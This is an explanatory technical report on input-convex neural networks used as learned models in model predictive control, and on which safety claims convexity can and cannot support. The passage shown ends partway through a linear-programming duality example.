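# Do convex learned models give verifiable safety guarantees in planning and control?

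## What would a safety guarantee for a learned planner have to show?

A planner is a program that chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Engineers usually write this choice as an optimisation problem, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) divides into a model of how the system behaves, a cost function that represents the task, and constraints that represent safety. The numbers the planner can set are its decision variables, such as the heat to remove from a room in each coming hour or the points that fix a car's path.

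For many systems, nobody has a usable formula for one of these parts. A detailed physical model of a building can take years to develop (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018, *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*), and simple linear models may fit poorly. So researchers train a neural network on recorded data and use it in place of the formula. Some also restrict the network to be convex, which means roughly that its output curves upward like a bowl, because a planner can then often find the best plan with certainty. Whether that justifies calling the planner safe depends on what a safety guarantee has to show, and it has to show several different things.

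### A room to keep cool

Bünning, Schalbetter and colleagues (2020), in *Input Convex Neural Networks for Building MPC*, cooled two bedrooms of an occupied apartment in Switzerland with a planner of this kind. A small network (four layers, eight or nine nodes in each) predicted the change in bedroom temperature over the next step from the sunshine, the time of day, the recent temperatures and the cooling energy. The planner was meant to keep the temperature between 22 and 25 °C from 6 am to 10 pm, and between 22 and 23 °C at night. It planned seven hours ahead and could remove at most 0.6 kWh of heat per step.

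Write xₖ for the temperature at step k, uₖ for the cooling and dₖ for the things nobody controls, such as the sun. The planner then solves:

- minimise the sum of the costs J(xₖ₊₁, uₖ) over all steps,
- subject to the dynamics xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ),
- the safety constraint c(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0,
- and the limits on uₖ.

Throughout, c(x) ≤ 0 means "safe". For the daytime limit, c(x) = x − 25, which is −1 at 24 °C and +1 at 26 °C. A hat marks the learned version of a function. In the apartment, the limit is known and the forecast is learned, so ĉ is the forecast temperature minus 25. The "learned problem" is the one the computer solves, with the hatted functions in place of the true ones.

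The planner applies only the first action of its seven-hour schedule, then measures the temperature again and solves a new problem from there. This loop is called model predictive control (MPC). Re-planning uses new measurements to correct old forecast errors, but it also means that the system's behaviour results from a long sequence of optimisation problems, each starting from the temperature measured after the previous action.

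### Where the network goes

In the apartment example, the network models the dynamics, but a network can also model the cost. In *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan a lane change in front of a human driver. Their network scores how dangerous a trajectory is, given recent traffic, and the planner weighs that score against comfort. Including danger in the cost is a weaker safeguard than constraining it. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the cost only encourages. A danger score in the cost is closest to the third kind.

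The constraint can also be a neural network. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) trains one to predict the distance in metres to the nearest violation, and its planner accepts an action only if the remaining margin shrinks by no more than a fixed fraction per step. The planner also uses learned models of the dynamics, reward and long-run value, so nearly every part of the problem is an estimate.

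All these cases are hard because the network's inputs include the decision variables. A network that forecasts tomorrow's weather gives the planner a fixed number, and the optimisation proceeds as before. A network that forecasts the room temperature *as a function of the cooling* becomes part of the problem, and its shape determines how hard the problem is. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, write the general case as minimising h(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0 and y = f̂(x), where f̂ is the trained network. Usually f̂ is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which applies the function max(x, 0), replacing negative numbers with zero. Stacking weighted sums and ReLUs gives an output made of flat pieces, which in general do not form a bowl.

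### What convex means

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The temperatures from 22 to 25 form a convex set, but temperatures that are either at most 22 or at least 25 do not, because the segment from 20 to 26 includes 23, which is outside the set.

A function f is convex if, for any two inputs w and v and any θ between 0 and 1,

f(θw + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θf(w) + (1 − θ)f(v).

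A convex function's value between two inputs is at most the straight-line interpolation of its values at those inputs. For x² at −1 and 3, the value at the midpoint is 1, while interpolation gives 5. *Optimality conditions and convexity* (Udell, 2025) gives (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5) as an example of a nonconvex function. It is zero at 1 and 3 but equals 3 halfway between them, where interpolation gives 0.

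The sublevel set of f at level t contains the inputs where f(x) ≤ t, and the superlevel set contains those where f(x) ≥ t. For f(x) = x² at level 4, the sublevel set is the interval from −2 to 2, and the superlevel set is two separate pieces, x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2. The sublevel sets of a convex function are always convex. If f is at most t at both ends of a segment, the linear interpolation between those two values is also at most t, and a convex f never exceeds that interpolation. This argument doesn't work for superlevel sets, though some convex functions, such as f(x) = x, do have convex superlevel sets.

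The sign matters because a convex c makes the safe set convex when safety is written as c(x) ≤ 0, but generally not when it is written as c(x) ≥ 0. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal as a recurring problem in power-grid scheduling, where a convex network scores the stability of the grid, and notes that it invalidates the global guarantees of some standard algorithms. Part of the control literature writes safety as h(x) ≥ 0. Setting c = −h converts this to c(x) ≤ 0, so −h has to be convex.

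A global minimum is a feasible point whose value is no higher than that of any other feasible point, while a local minimum only has to meet that condition among nearby feasible points. The function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has a local minimum at −1, with value −5, and its global minimum at 2, with value −32. A method that moves downhill in small steps from −1.5 stops at −1, and nothing it has computed shows that a much lower minimum exists.

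Any local minimum of a convex function on a convex feasible set is also a global minimum. eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* gives a short proof. Let x* be a local minimum, y any other feasible point, and z the point a fraction θ of the way from x* to y. Because the set is convex, z is feasible. Because the function is convex, f(z) is at most f(x*) + θ(f(y) − f(x*)). For small θ, z is close to x*, so f(z) is at least f(x*). Therefore f(y) cannot be lower than f(x*). The proof requires both the set and the function to be convex. For example, on the superlevel set x² ≥ 4, which is not convex, the convex function (x − 1)² has a local minimum at x = −2 with value 9, but its value at x = 2 is 1.

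Convexity also makes some answers easy to check. A certificate is data that let a third party check a claim with less computation than solving the problem again. For a smooth convex function without constraints, any point where the slope is zero is a global minimum, so the certificate needs little more than the point itself. Without convexity, a zero slope doesn't prove that a point is a minimum. For example, x³ has zero slope at 0 but no minimum there.

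A convex network does not automatically produce a convex planning problem. In the standard form that Udell gives, the cost and all the functions in "≤ 0" constraints must be convex, and every equality must be affine (linear plus a constant). Learned dynamics enter the problem as an equality constraint, which is not affine if f̂ is curved. For this reason, *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) derives extra conditions for chemical plants.

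### Five claims

Someone who calls a learned planner safe could mean any of the following.

1. The plan is optimal for the learned problem.
2. The plan meets the learned constraints.
3. Meeting the learned constraints implies meeting the true ones.
4. The next planning problem will have a solution.
5. The real system stays safe.

Suppose the planner produces a cooling schedule for the bedroom at 3 pm. Claim 1 is that no other permitted schedule has a lower cost when the same network makes the forecasts. This can be shown mathematically, either by proving that the problem is convex and checking that the solver stopped at a minimum, or, if the problem is not convex, by a search that rules out every alternative. Neither method uses measurements of the bedroom's temperature, so the claim can be true even if the network is badly wrong. *CDiNN* (2021), which builds networks as one convex function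 minus another, warns that if the real relationship is not convex, the optimum of a convex model "might not be close to true global optimum".

Claim 2 is the easiest to check because it only requires running the schedule through the network and confirming that the forecasts (24.6, 24.9 and 24.7) are all at most 25. This takes a few evaluations and works for a network of any shape. When the solver finds no acceptable schedule, it is harder to tell whether none exists or the solver failed to find one.

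Claim 3 is about the actual room. If the forecast is never more than 0.4 °C too low, a planner that keeps the forecast at or below 24.6 °C keeps the room at or below 25 °C. Showing this requires an error bound that covers every situation the planner might steer into, or at least a probability that the bound holds. Ordinary accuracy tests don't provide such a bound. Bünning and colleagues split a year of measurements into twelve months, trained on nine, tested on the other three, repeated this a hundred times for each network and reported mean squared errors. A mean over recorded days is weak evidence about the worst case on an untried schedule. Because the planner picks the cheapest schedule that looks acceptable, it will also tend to favour schedules where the network forecasts too little warming. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning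 via Input Convex Action Correction*, describe the same effect in reinforcement learning from historical data, where maximising over actions absent from the data leads to policies that exploit value that does not exist.

A planner can satisfy all of this now and still be unable to meet the constraints later, which is the problem claim 4 covers. Suppose a planner looks only two hours ahead, and full cooling lowers the room temperature by half a degree an hour. At 8 pm the room is at 24.8 °C, which is allowed, and the 10 pm limit of 23 °C enters the planner's horizon for the first time. Full cooling would only bring the room down to 23.8 °C by 10 pm, so no schedule meets the constraints, even though every earlier plan was optimal and every forecast exact. A seven-hour horizon would have included the limit from 3 pm.

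A safety guarantee would have to show recursive feasibility, which means that if the current planning problem has a solution, every later one will too. This requires an argument that some control action can always keep the system inside a given region. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) notes that a raw constraint set, the states that satisfy the system's limits, is in general not "control invariant", meaning that a system inside it may have no way to stay there, and that this property needs separate certification. *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (2017) provides that certification with a safe set and a matching control law. Any controller, even an unsafe one, may run while the state is in the interior of the set.

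Bünning and colleagues took a more practical approach and let the planner break the temperature limits with a penalty. Their objective added u² for cooling and 100ε² for a forecast ε degrees outside the limits. An overshoot of 0.06 °C therefore adds as much to the objective as one step at full cooling, which strongly discourages overshoots. The problem now always has a solution, but claim 2 is weaker because the plan only has to meet a limit that the planner may loosen.

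Claim 5 is the one that occupants care about, and it covers everything that can happen to the room. One kind of evidence for it is a worst-case argument. In tube-based MPC, which Brunke and colleagues describe, the planner works to tightened limits while a second controller keeps the true state within a fixed distance of the planned one, for every disturbance up to a stated size. The guarantee therefore depends on real disturbances staying within that size. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) adds a check during operation. Its safety controller overrides the learning controller when the computed guarantee requires it or when new observations undermine confidence in that guarantee. A quadrotor learned to fly this way without crashing. Such trials are also evidence of safety, but only for the conditions tested.

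In the apartment, such evidence would have had to cover both unexpected heat and lost connections. On the second day of the first experiment, high winds caused the window blinds to open automatically, and the sun heated the bedroom past its limit even though the cooling was already at full capacity. A bound on disturbances would have had to include open blinds. At other times the planner lost its connection to the valves, which required a fallback outside the planner, and the ordinary thermostat took over.

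### The thesis in its strong form

This report tests the claim that convexity gives globally optimal, checkable, safe plans that non-convex models cannot give. Few authors state the whole claim in one sentence. Chen and colleagues come close on optimality, writing that their convex networks guarantee a solution that is "unique and globally optimal", whereas earlier robotics researchers with a conventional network "cannot solve the MPC problem to global optimality". Convexity alone does not guarantee a unique solution, however. Farina (2025), in *The special case of convex functions*, proves uniqueness for strictly convex functions, and the ReLU, which is convex but not strictly so, has a minimum at every x ≤ 0. Recent work on buildings makes both of Chen and colleagues' points about global optimality. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control*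 (2026) presents convexity by construction as the way to a global optimum, and *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026) says that standard networks can remove the guarantee of one.

Durkin and colleagues are more explicit about safety, calling their convex network a safety layer. The network scores control actions for a simulated chemical reactor, and a correction step moves each proposed action in the direction that lowers its score. Yang and colleagues are more cautious, and recommend convex networks where the underlying phenomenon is "approximately convex".

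Convexity is a property of the learned functions, so it bears directly on whether the plan is optimal for the learned problem (claim 1). If the learned constraints are also convex, it bears on finding a plan that meets them or proving that none exists (claim 2). "Checkable" refers to these two claims, while "safe" also covers the true limits, the next problem and the real room (claims 3 to 5). Those three claims require more than convexity, such as an error bound, an invariant region and a limit on disturbances.

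The phrase "cannot give" covers every rival method, and some of these are exact. Liu and colleagues describe how to encode any ReLU network, convex or otherwise, as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables. The computation required can become prohibitive as the network grows. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies a tool built for verifying general networks to a one-step MPC problem with actuator limits and a safety threshold. A fair test of the thesis has to compare convex models with methods like these, as well as with downhill search on an unrestricted network.

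## How is a network made convex, and what can it no longer represent?

A planner can rely on convexity only if the network curves upward everywhere, including at inputs that no training example covers. Measurements can't establish this, so engineers build convexity into the network. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced the standard method, the input-convex neural network (ICNN). An ICNN is an ordinary network with restrictions on the signs of some weights and on the activation, which is the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Under these restrictions, some convex functions need a much deeper network than they otherwise would, and an ICNN of any size can't represent a function that isn't convex.

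### Two rules

An ICNN turns an input x into a series of layers z₁, z₂, …, zₖ by the recursion

zᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢx + bᵢ), starting from z₀ = 0.

The output is the last layer, which holds a single number. The matrix Wᵢ weights the previous layer, Vᵢ weights the raw input, bᵢ is a list of constants (the biases), and gᵢ is the activation. The output is convex in x if

- no entry of any Wᵢ is negative, and
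- every gᵢ is convex and non-decreasing.

The entries of Vᵢ and bᵢ can have any sign. The ReLU and the identity function satisfy the second rule, but S-shaped activations such as the hyperbolic tangent don't. Designers often use the identity function in the last layer so that the output can be negative.

The proof goes one layer at a time. The starting layer is constant, so it is convex. Suppose every entry of zᵢ is convex in x. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, because multiplying the defining inequalities by such weights and adding them up keeps their direction. Adding Vᵢx + bᵢ does no harm, because an affine function satisfies the definition with equality. Call one entry of the result h, and take any two inputs w and v. Then

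g(h(θw + (1 − θ)v)) ≤ g(θh(w) + (1 − θ)h(v)) ≤ θg(h(w)) + (1 − θ)g(h(v)).

The left-hand inequality holds because h is convex and g never decreases, and the right-hand one holds because g is convex. Every entry of zᵢ₊₁ is therefore convex. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output is convex too.

A network that breaks either rule may not be convex. With a negative hidden weight, a network can compute −ReLU(x), which bends downward at 0. With an activation that is convex but decreasing, such as max(−t, 0), a network can turn the convex function |x| − 1 into max(1 − |x|, 0), which peaks at 0.

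The rules also make convexity easy to verify. A third party who has the weights only needs to check the signs of the entries in the W matrices and look up the activation. The signs are a certificate in the sense of the previous section, and this certificate covers every input, including those far from the training data.

### Why the input skips ahead

In most networks, each layer takes input only from the layer before it. The term Vᵢx adds skip connections (Amos and colleagues call them "passthrough" layers) that feed the raw input directly into every later layer. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't need them because it can carry x forward as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). An ICNN can't use that formula because it requires a negative weight on a hidden unit.

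The absolute value shows how this works with a single unit:

|u| = −u + 2·ReLU(u).

The formula |u| = −u + 2·ReLU(u) gives −3 + 6 = 3 at u = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2 at u = −2. The hidden unit's weight of 2 is allowed because it is not negative. The weight of −1 is on the skip connection from u, where weights can be positive or negative. Swapping both signs gives u − 2·ReLU(u) = −|u|, which is concave and has a negative hidden weight, which is not allowed.

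Chen and colleagues treat the minus sign differently. They give the network a second input v, add the constraint v = −u to the planning problem, and write |u| = v + 2·ReLU(u), so that every weight is non-negative. They do this because they chain copies of the network over several time steps, but they concede that doubling the inputs may make training harder. The second input is essential when the weights on the input must also be non-negative. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights can't approximate max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. Raising an input of such a network can't lower its slope with respect to any input, but the slope of max(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₁ drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ overtakes x₁.

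### Convex in the chosen inputs only

A planner needs convexity only in the variables it chooses. In the apartment example, the planner sets the cooling, but the temperature forecast also depends on the sunshine and the time of day. Requiring the forecast to be convex in the time of day would not help the planner and could ruin the fit.

For such cases Amos and colleagues designed a partially input-convex network f(d, x), which is convex in x and unrestricted in d. It has two paths. An ordinary network processes d and produces hidden values at each layer. From these it computes three lists of numbers, αᵢ, βᵢ and γᵢ, which steer the convex path:

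zᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ(Wᵢ(zᵢ ∘ [αᵢ]₊) + Vᵢ(x ∘ βᵢ) + γᵢ).

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Once d is known, the three lists are constants and the network is an ICNN in x. Clipping αᵢ keeps its effective hidden weights non-negative. This family contains every fully convex network and every ordinary feedforward network with the same number of layers.

The guarantee doesn't extend to choosing d and x together. For any fixed d, the product d·x is linear in x and therefore convex. But it isn't convex in d and x jointly, because it equals −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and rises to 0 halfway between them. A designer who later lets the planner choose an input that used to be context, such as the position of the window blinds, loses the guarantee of convexity even if the network's weights stay the same.

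### Training

Ordinary training can make hidden weights negative, so the usual fix is to set negative ones to zero after each training step. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) uses a floor of 10⁻⁸ instead of zero. It also mentions adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² to the output, which makes the function strongly convex and so gives a planner a unique minimum.

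Clipping undoes part of each step, and Liu and colleagues note that this can slow training. A somewhat larger step size often helps, at some risk of instability. Starting weights are usually drawn at random around zero, so about half would be negative and the first clipping would set them to zero. If all the weights start positive, the contributions to a unit add up and rarely cancel. *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) derives a starting scheme for this case.

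An ICNN is convex in its inputs, but Amos and colleagues stress that finding its weights is still a non-convex problem. Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, each with its own provable optimum.

Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent convex network to predict the energy use of a simulated twelve-storey office building. On two months of test data, its root-mean-square error was 0.054, compared with 0.051 for an unrestricted recurrent network and 0.240 for a linear circuit model. The restrictions therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, though this task evidently suits convex models.

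The results of Amos and colleagues are more mixed. They trained networks to fill in the missing half of face photographs. The convex network had a mean squared error of 872.0 with plain gradient descent and 833.0 with a better solver they devised, while a network with the convexity constraint relaxed had 850.9. They conclude that convexity doesn't seem to hurt performance on this task, which is fair, though the convex network had the lower error only with the better solver. They also used the ICNN to score possible actions for simulated robots. Its reward on one running task was 3,823, against 2,910 for the better of two rival methods, but on a walking task it was 298 against 1,604. The robot tests compare whole learning algorithms, so they can't isolate the effect of convexity.

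### Every convex function, given enough layers

Chen and colleagues prove that ICNNs can approximate any Lipschitz convex function on a compact domain to any desired accuracy. A Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and a compact domain is closed and bounded, like the range of an actuator.

The proof has two steps. A convex function lies on or above all its tangents, so the maximum of enough tangents can approximate it as closely as we like. For x² on [−1, 1], the tangents at −1, 0 and 1 are −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1. Their maximum equals x² at those three points and is at most 1/4 too low between them. Tangents at five evenly spaced points reduce the largest error to 1/16.

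The other step builds a network that computes the maximum exactly, using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. For the three tangents, the network is

- z₁ = ReLU(−2x − 1),
- z₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 2x + 1),
- output = z₂ + 2x − 1.

At x = −1 this gives z₁ = 1, z₂ = 4 and the correct output of 1. The only hidden weights are the two 1s in front of z₁ and z₂, and everything else enters through biases and skip connections. Park and Kim (2026) state in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* that, in general, m affine pieces need m − 1 hidden layers with one unit each.

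An accurate approximation can need a very large number of pieces. For smooth convex functions of n inputs, Park and Kim show that the worst-case error of the best m-piece maximum, counting errors in both value and slope, shrinks like m^(−1/n). Halving the error then takes 2ⁿ times as many pieces, which is 65,536 times as many for the office building's sixteen control variables.

An ICNN can represent a function with fewer hidden units than the function has affine pieces, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer it to fitting the pieces directly. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_K| needs only K hidden units, but writing it as a maximum of affine functions takes 2^K pieces, one for each combination of signs.

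### Convex networks that break the rules

The two rules are sufficient for convexity but not necessary, and the difference matters for networks of a fixed size. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, asked whether ICNNs cover every convex function that an unrestricted network with the same layers and widths can compute. With one hidden layer they do. With two hidden layers they don't, and the counterexample is small enough to check by hand. Let a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and take

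f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−a + b − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5).

The −1 in front of a violates the sign rule, so convexity could fail at x₁ = 0, where a starts to grow. To the left of that line, f doesn't change with x₁. To the right, the term with the −1 contributes a slope of −1, but only where b > 1. The other term is also active there and contributes +2, so the slope rises from 0 to 1. Where b is between 0.5 and 1, the slope rises to 2, and where b is below 0.5, it stays at 0. Since the slope never drops at this line and all the other kinks come from positive weights, f is convex. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units can compute f, although a deeper one can.

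The same reasoning yields an exact test. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is affine on each, so it can fail to be convex only at the border between two neighbouring regions. For each border, the test picks a point p on one side and a point q on the other, with the segment between them crossing the border, and checks that

(∇f(p) − ∇f(q)) · (p − q) ≥ 0,

where ∇f is the list of slopes. In words, the slope along the line from q to p must not fall at the crossing. If every border passes, the network is convex, and if any border fails, it isn't. One pair of points per border is enough because the slopes are constant within each region.

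The number of regions limits this test, and Gagneux and colleagues present their algorithm as practical for small networks. A much faster exact test is unlikely to exist. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network with three or more layers is convex is hard in the number of inputs. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the worst-case running time of any method grows like the size of the network's description raised to a power proportional to that number. Confirming that an unrestricted network is convex may therefore be infeasible even when it is. An engineer can confirm that an ICNN is convex in one pass over the weights, which is a good reason to accept restrictions stricter than convexity requires.

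### Depth

The chain of tangents above used one layer per extra piece. An unrestricted network can find the largest of n numbers in about log₂ n rounds by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. An ICNN can't do the same because it can subtract raw inputs but not hidden values. If M₁ and M₂ are the results of two earlier comparisons, the next round computes max(M₁, M₂) = ReLU(M₁ − M₂) + M₂, which subtracts the hidden value M₂.

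Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs at least n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, however wide the layers are, so the chain that compares the numbers one at a time is as shallow as possible. They also show that for every k, some convex function of three inputs needs more than k hidden layers as an ICNN but only two in an unrestricted network.

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, prove that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can reproduce any ReLU network exactly. Bakaev and four co-authors had earlier disproved a conjecture that the maximum of n numbers requires at least log₂ n hidden layers, by computing the maximum of five numbers with two layers instead of three. Brunck and colleagues' constructions rely on adding and subtracting many simple pieces until only the wanted function is left, and the sign rule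 forbids that kind of subtraction. The two layers may also be very large. One of the two proofs uses a family of pieces indexed by the orderings of the inputs, and ten inputs have 3.6 million orderings.

These depth bounds matter less for a planner because they concern exact equality, and a trained network is an approximation anyway. A planner can also keep many maxima out of the network. The constraint max(c₁, …, cₘ) ≤ 0 is the same as m separate constraints cᵢ ≤ 0, each of which can have its own small ICNN. In practice, though, an ICNN may need more layers than a plain network for the same accuracy, and deep networks with clipped weights are harder to train.

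### When the truth isn't convex

A larger network solves the depth problem, but it doesn't help at all if the real function is not convex. Take −x² on [−1, 1], a hill with its top at 0. Let f be any convex function and e its largest error on that interval. At the two ends the true value is −1, so f is at most −1 + e there. At the top the true value is 0, so f(0) is at least −e. Convexity requires f(0) to be no higher than the average of the two end values, which gives

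−e ≤ f(0) ≤ −1 + e,

and so e ≥ 1/2. The constant function −1/2 achieves exactly this error. It is the best convex fit, and it contains no trace of the hill. Neither the amount of data nor the size of the network appears anywhere in the argument.

Training usually minimises the mean squared error, so it does slightly worse by this measure. For evenly spread data, the convex fit with the lowest mean squared error is the constant −1/3. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.30, but its error at the ends of the interval is 2/3.

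The argument works for any function and any three evenly spaced points on a line. If the true value at the middle point exceeds the average of the outer two by g, every convex fit is wrong by at least g/2 at one of the three. Udell's cubic from the previous section, (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5), is 0 at 1 and 3 and equals 3 at 2, so any convex model of it is off by at least 1.5 at one of these points. The bound is small when the bend is slight or the operating range is narrow. For −x² on [−r, r], the unavoidable error is r²/2, which is 0.005 for r = 0.1.

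If the misfitted function is the cost, the planner can choose badly. A planner that minimises −x² should go to one of the ends, but under the constant model every position is a global optimum, including 0, where the true cost is highest. A proof of optimality for the learned problem (claim 1) would still be valid, but it would not show that the chosen position is good under the true cost.

Errors in a safety constraint are worse. Suppose a robot moves along a track from −1 to 1 and must stay at least 0.5 from a post at 0. The constraint is c(x) = 0.25 − x² ≤ 0. The convex fit with the smallest worst-case error is ĉ(x) = −0.25, which is negative everywhere, so the planner treats the whole track as safe and may drive the robot into the post. If the required distance is 0.8 instead, then c(x) = 0.64 − x² and the fit is the constant 0.14, which is positive everywhere, so the planner finds no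 permitted position even though both ends of the track are safe. Least-squares fits lead to the same two outcomes. In the first case, the plan meets the learned constraint and a third party can verify that it does (claim 2), but the step from the learned constraint to the true one (claim 3) fails.

A safety margin doesn't fix the model. Requiring ĉ(x) ≤ −0.5 would guarantee true safety, because the largest error is 0.5, but ĉ is −0.25 everywhere, so no position qualifies. It works better to use a model that never underestimates the danger. The convex function 0.5 − x is one, because it exceeds 0.25 − x² by (x − 0.5)², which is never negative. A planner that uses it is safe but confined to x ≥ 0.5, so it can't use the left half of the track, which was just as good. Ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally, so it will not find this function.

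### Families slightly wider than convex

Park and Kim extend ICNNs to semiconvex functions, which become convex when a fixed quadratic, (ρ/2)‖x‖², is added. Their network is an ICNN minus that quadratic, and it approximates semiconvex functions at the same rate as an ICNN approximates convex ones. It can represent the hill −x² exactly, because adding the quadratic with ρ = 2 gives 0, which is convex. But the accurate model is still a hill, so the planner's minimisation over it is as non-convex as before.

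Quasiconvexity is more useful for constraints. A function is quasiconvex if all its sublevel sets are convex, and only the sublevel set matters for a constraint c(x) ≤ 0. For example, √|x| is quasiconvex but not convex, and √|x| ≤ 1 describes the convex interval from −1 to 1. Park and Kim give one architecture for general quasiconvex functions and another for non-decreasing functions of convex functions. The general architecture has weaker guarantees. Their bound on its size grows like ε^−(n+1) for an error of ε with n inputs, compared with ε^−n for convex functions, and the guarantee covers the error in the values but not in the slopes.

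Costs are harder, because a planner adds them up over time steps and a sum of quasiconvex functions may not be quasiconvex. For example, if the cost over two steps is √|x₁| + √|x₂|, the total is 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) but about 1.41 halfway between them. Neither family helps with the post on the track, because the safe set there is two separate pieces, which no quasiconvex function can describe.

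In experiments with up to 32 inputs, Park and Kim compared their architectures with ordinary networks trained with a penalty for violating the desired shape. The penalised networks were sometimes more accurate, and they greatly reduced the violations at the sampled points. But a verifiable claim requires ruling out violations everywhere, which only the architectures do.

### Testing the assumption first

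Liu and colleagues recommend a simple diagnostic for engineers who don't know the shape of their target. It takes three small networks:

- a plain network trained on the target,
- an ICNN trained on the target,
- an ICNN trained on the target multiplied by −1.

The plain network can approximate any continuous function, so its accuracy on held-out data is the benchmark. If the ICNN trained on the target is nearly as accurate, the target is roughly convex. If the ICNN trained on the negated target comes closer to the benchmark, the target is roughly concave. If both are much less accurate, neither assumption is safe.

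For −x², the plain network's error would be close to zero, the ICNN trained on the target couldn't get below about 0.30, and the ICNN trained on the negated target would fit x² easily. Negation solves the problem if the planner wants to maximise a concave quantity, such as a yield, because that is the same as minimising a convex one. It doesn't solve it for a safety limit c(x) ≤ 0 when c is concave. If an ICNN f̂ fits −c, the limit becomes f̂(x) ≥ 0, which defines a superlevel set of a convex function, and such sets are generally not convex.

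The diagnostic can also be wrong in both directions. Held-out accuracy is an average, so a target that is nonconvex only in a small, rarely visited region can pass. The three-point bound helps here, because a single triple of reliable measurements with a large enough g rules out a good convex fit, however small the average error is. A small ICNN can also do worse than a small plain network on a perfectly convex target, because it can represent fewer convex functions at the same size and clipping slows its training. A moderate gap is therefore a reason to try a deeper ICNN before giving up on convexity.

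## What can be proved about one plan computed from a convex model?

Suppose a convex network fits its target well enough to use, and a planner has just computed a plan from it. Two of the five claims concern only this plan and the learned problem. Claim 1 is that the plan is optimal for that problem, and claim 2 is that it meets the learned constraints. For a ReLU network, linear programming can provide proofs of both. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to inequalities between weighted sums, and solvers routinely handle very large ones. Every linear program also has a companion problem, its dual, whose solutions serve as certificates.

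### A network as a list of inequalities

A ReLU unit computes z = max(a, 0), an equality with a kink in it, which a linear program can't contain. It can contain the two inequalities z ≥ a and z ≥ 0. This replacement is the epigraph form, after the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph. Applied to every unit of an ICNN, in the notation of the previous section, it gives:

- minimise zₖ, the network's output,
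- subject to zᵢ₊₁ ≥ Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢx + bᵢ for every layer,
- zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hidden layer,
- and the limits on x.

The inequalities allow a hidden value to be larger than the ReLU's true output, but this does not lower the minimum. No entry of any W is negative, so an overestimate in one layer cannot lower the values in later layers. For each x, the smallest possible zₖ is therefore exactly the network's output. In an ordinary network, a negative weight could turn an overestimated hidden value into an underestimated output, and the solver could return a minimum below the network's true output.

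Amos and colleagues described this linear program when they introduced ICNNs, but considered it impractical and used approximate methods. Liu and colleagues now solve planning problems containing an ICNN with 300 hidden units in less than a tenth of a second.

A small example shows the mechanics. A planner chooses the cooling x₁ for the first hour and x₂ for the second, each between 0 and 2 units. Cooling costs 1 per unit in the first hour and 2 in the second. The network has learned that each unit short of a total of 3 causes discomfort worth 4:

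f̂(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4·ReLU(3 − x₁ − x₂).

This is an ICNN with two skip connections and one hidden unit, whose weight is 4. The linear program minimises x₁ + 2x₂ + 4z subject to z ≥ 3 − x₁ − x₂, z ≥ 0 and the limits on x₁ and x₂. Its solution is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and z = 0, with an objective value of 4.

### A lower bound that anyone can check

A third party can confirm that no plan costs less than 4 without solving the program again. Pick any number ν between 0 and 4. Because z is at least 0 and at least 3 − x₁ − x₂, the term 4z is at least ν(3 − x₁ − x₂), and so

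f̂(x₁, x₂) ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ + ν(3 − x₁ − x₂).

With ν = 2, the right-hand side is 6 − x₁. Since x₁ is at most 2, every plan costs at least 4. The certificate consists of ν = 2 and the limit x₁ ≤ 2.

The dual problem is the search for the best such bound. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the multipliers on the limits x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2. The dual is to maximise 3ν − 2μ₁ − 2μ₂ subject to

- ν ≤ 4,
- ν − μ₁ ≤ 1,
- ν − μ₂ ≤ 2,

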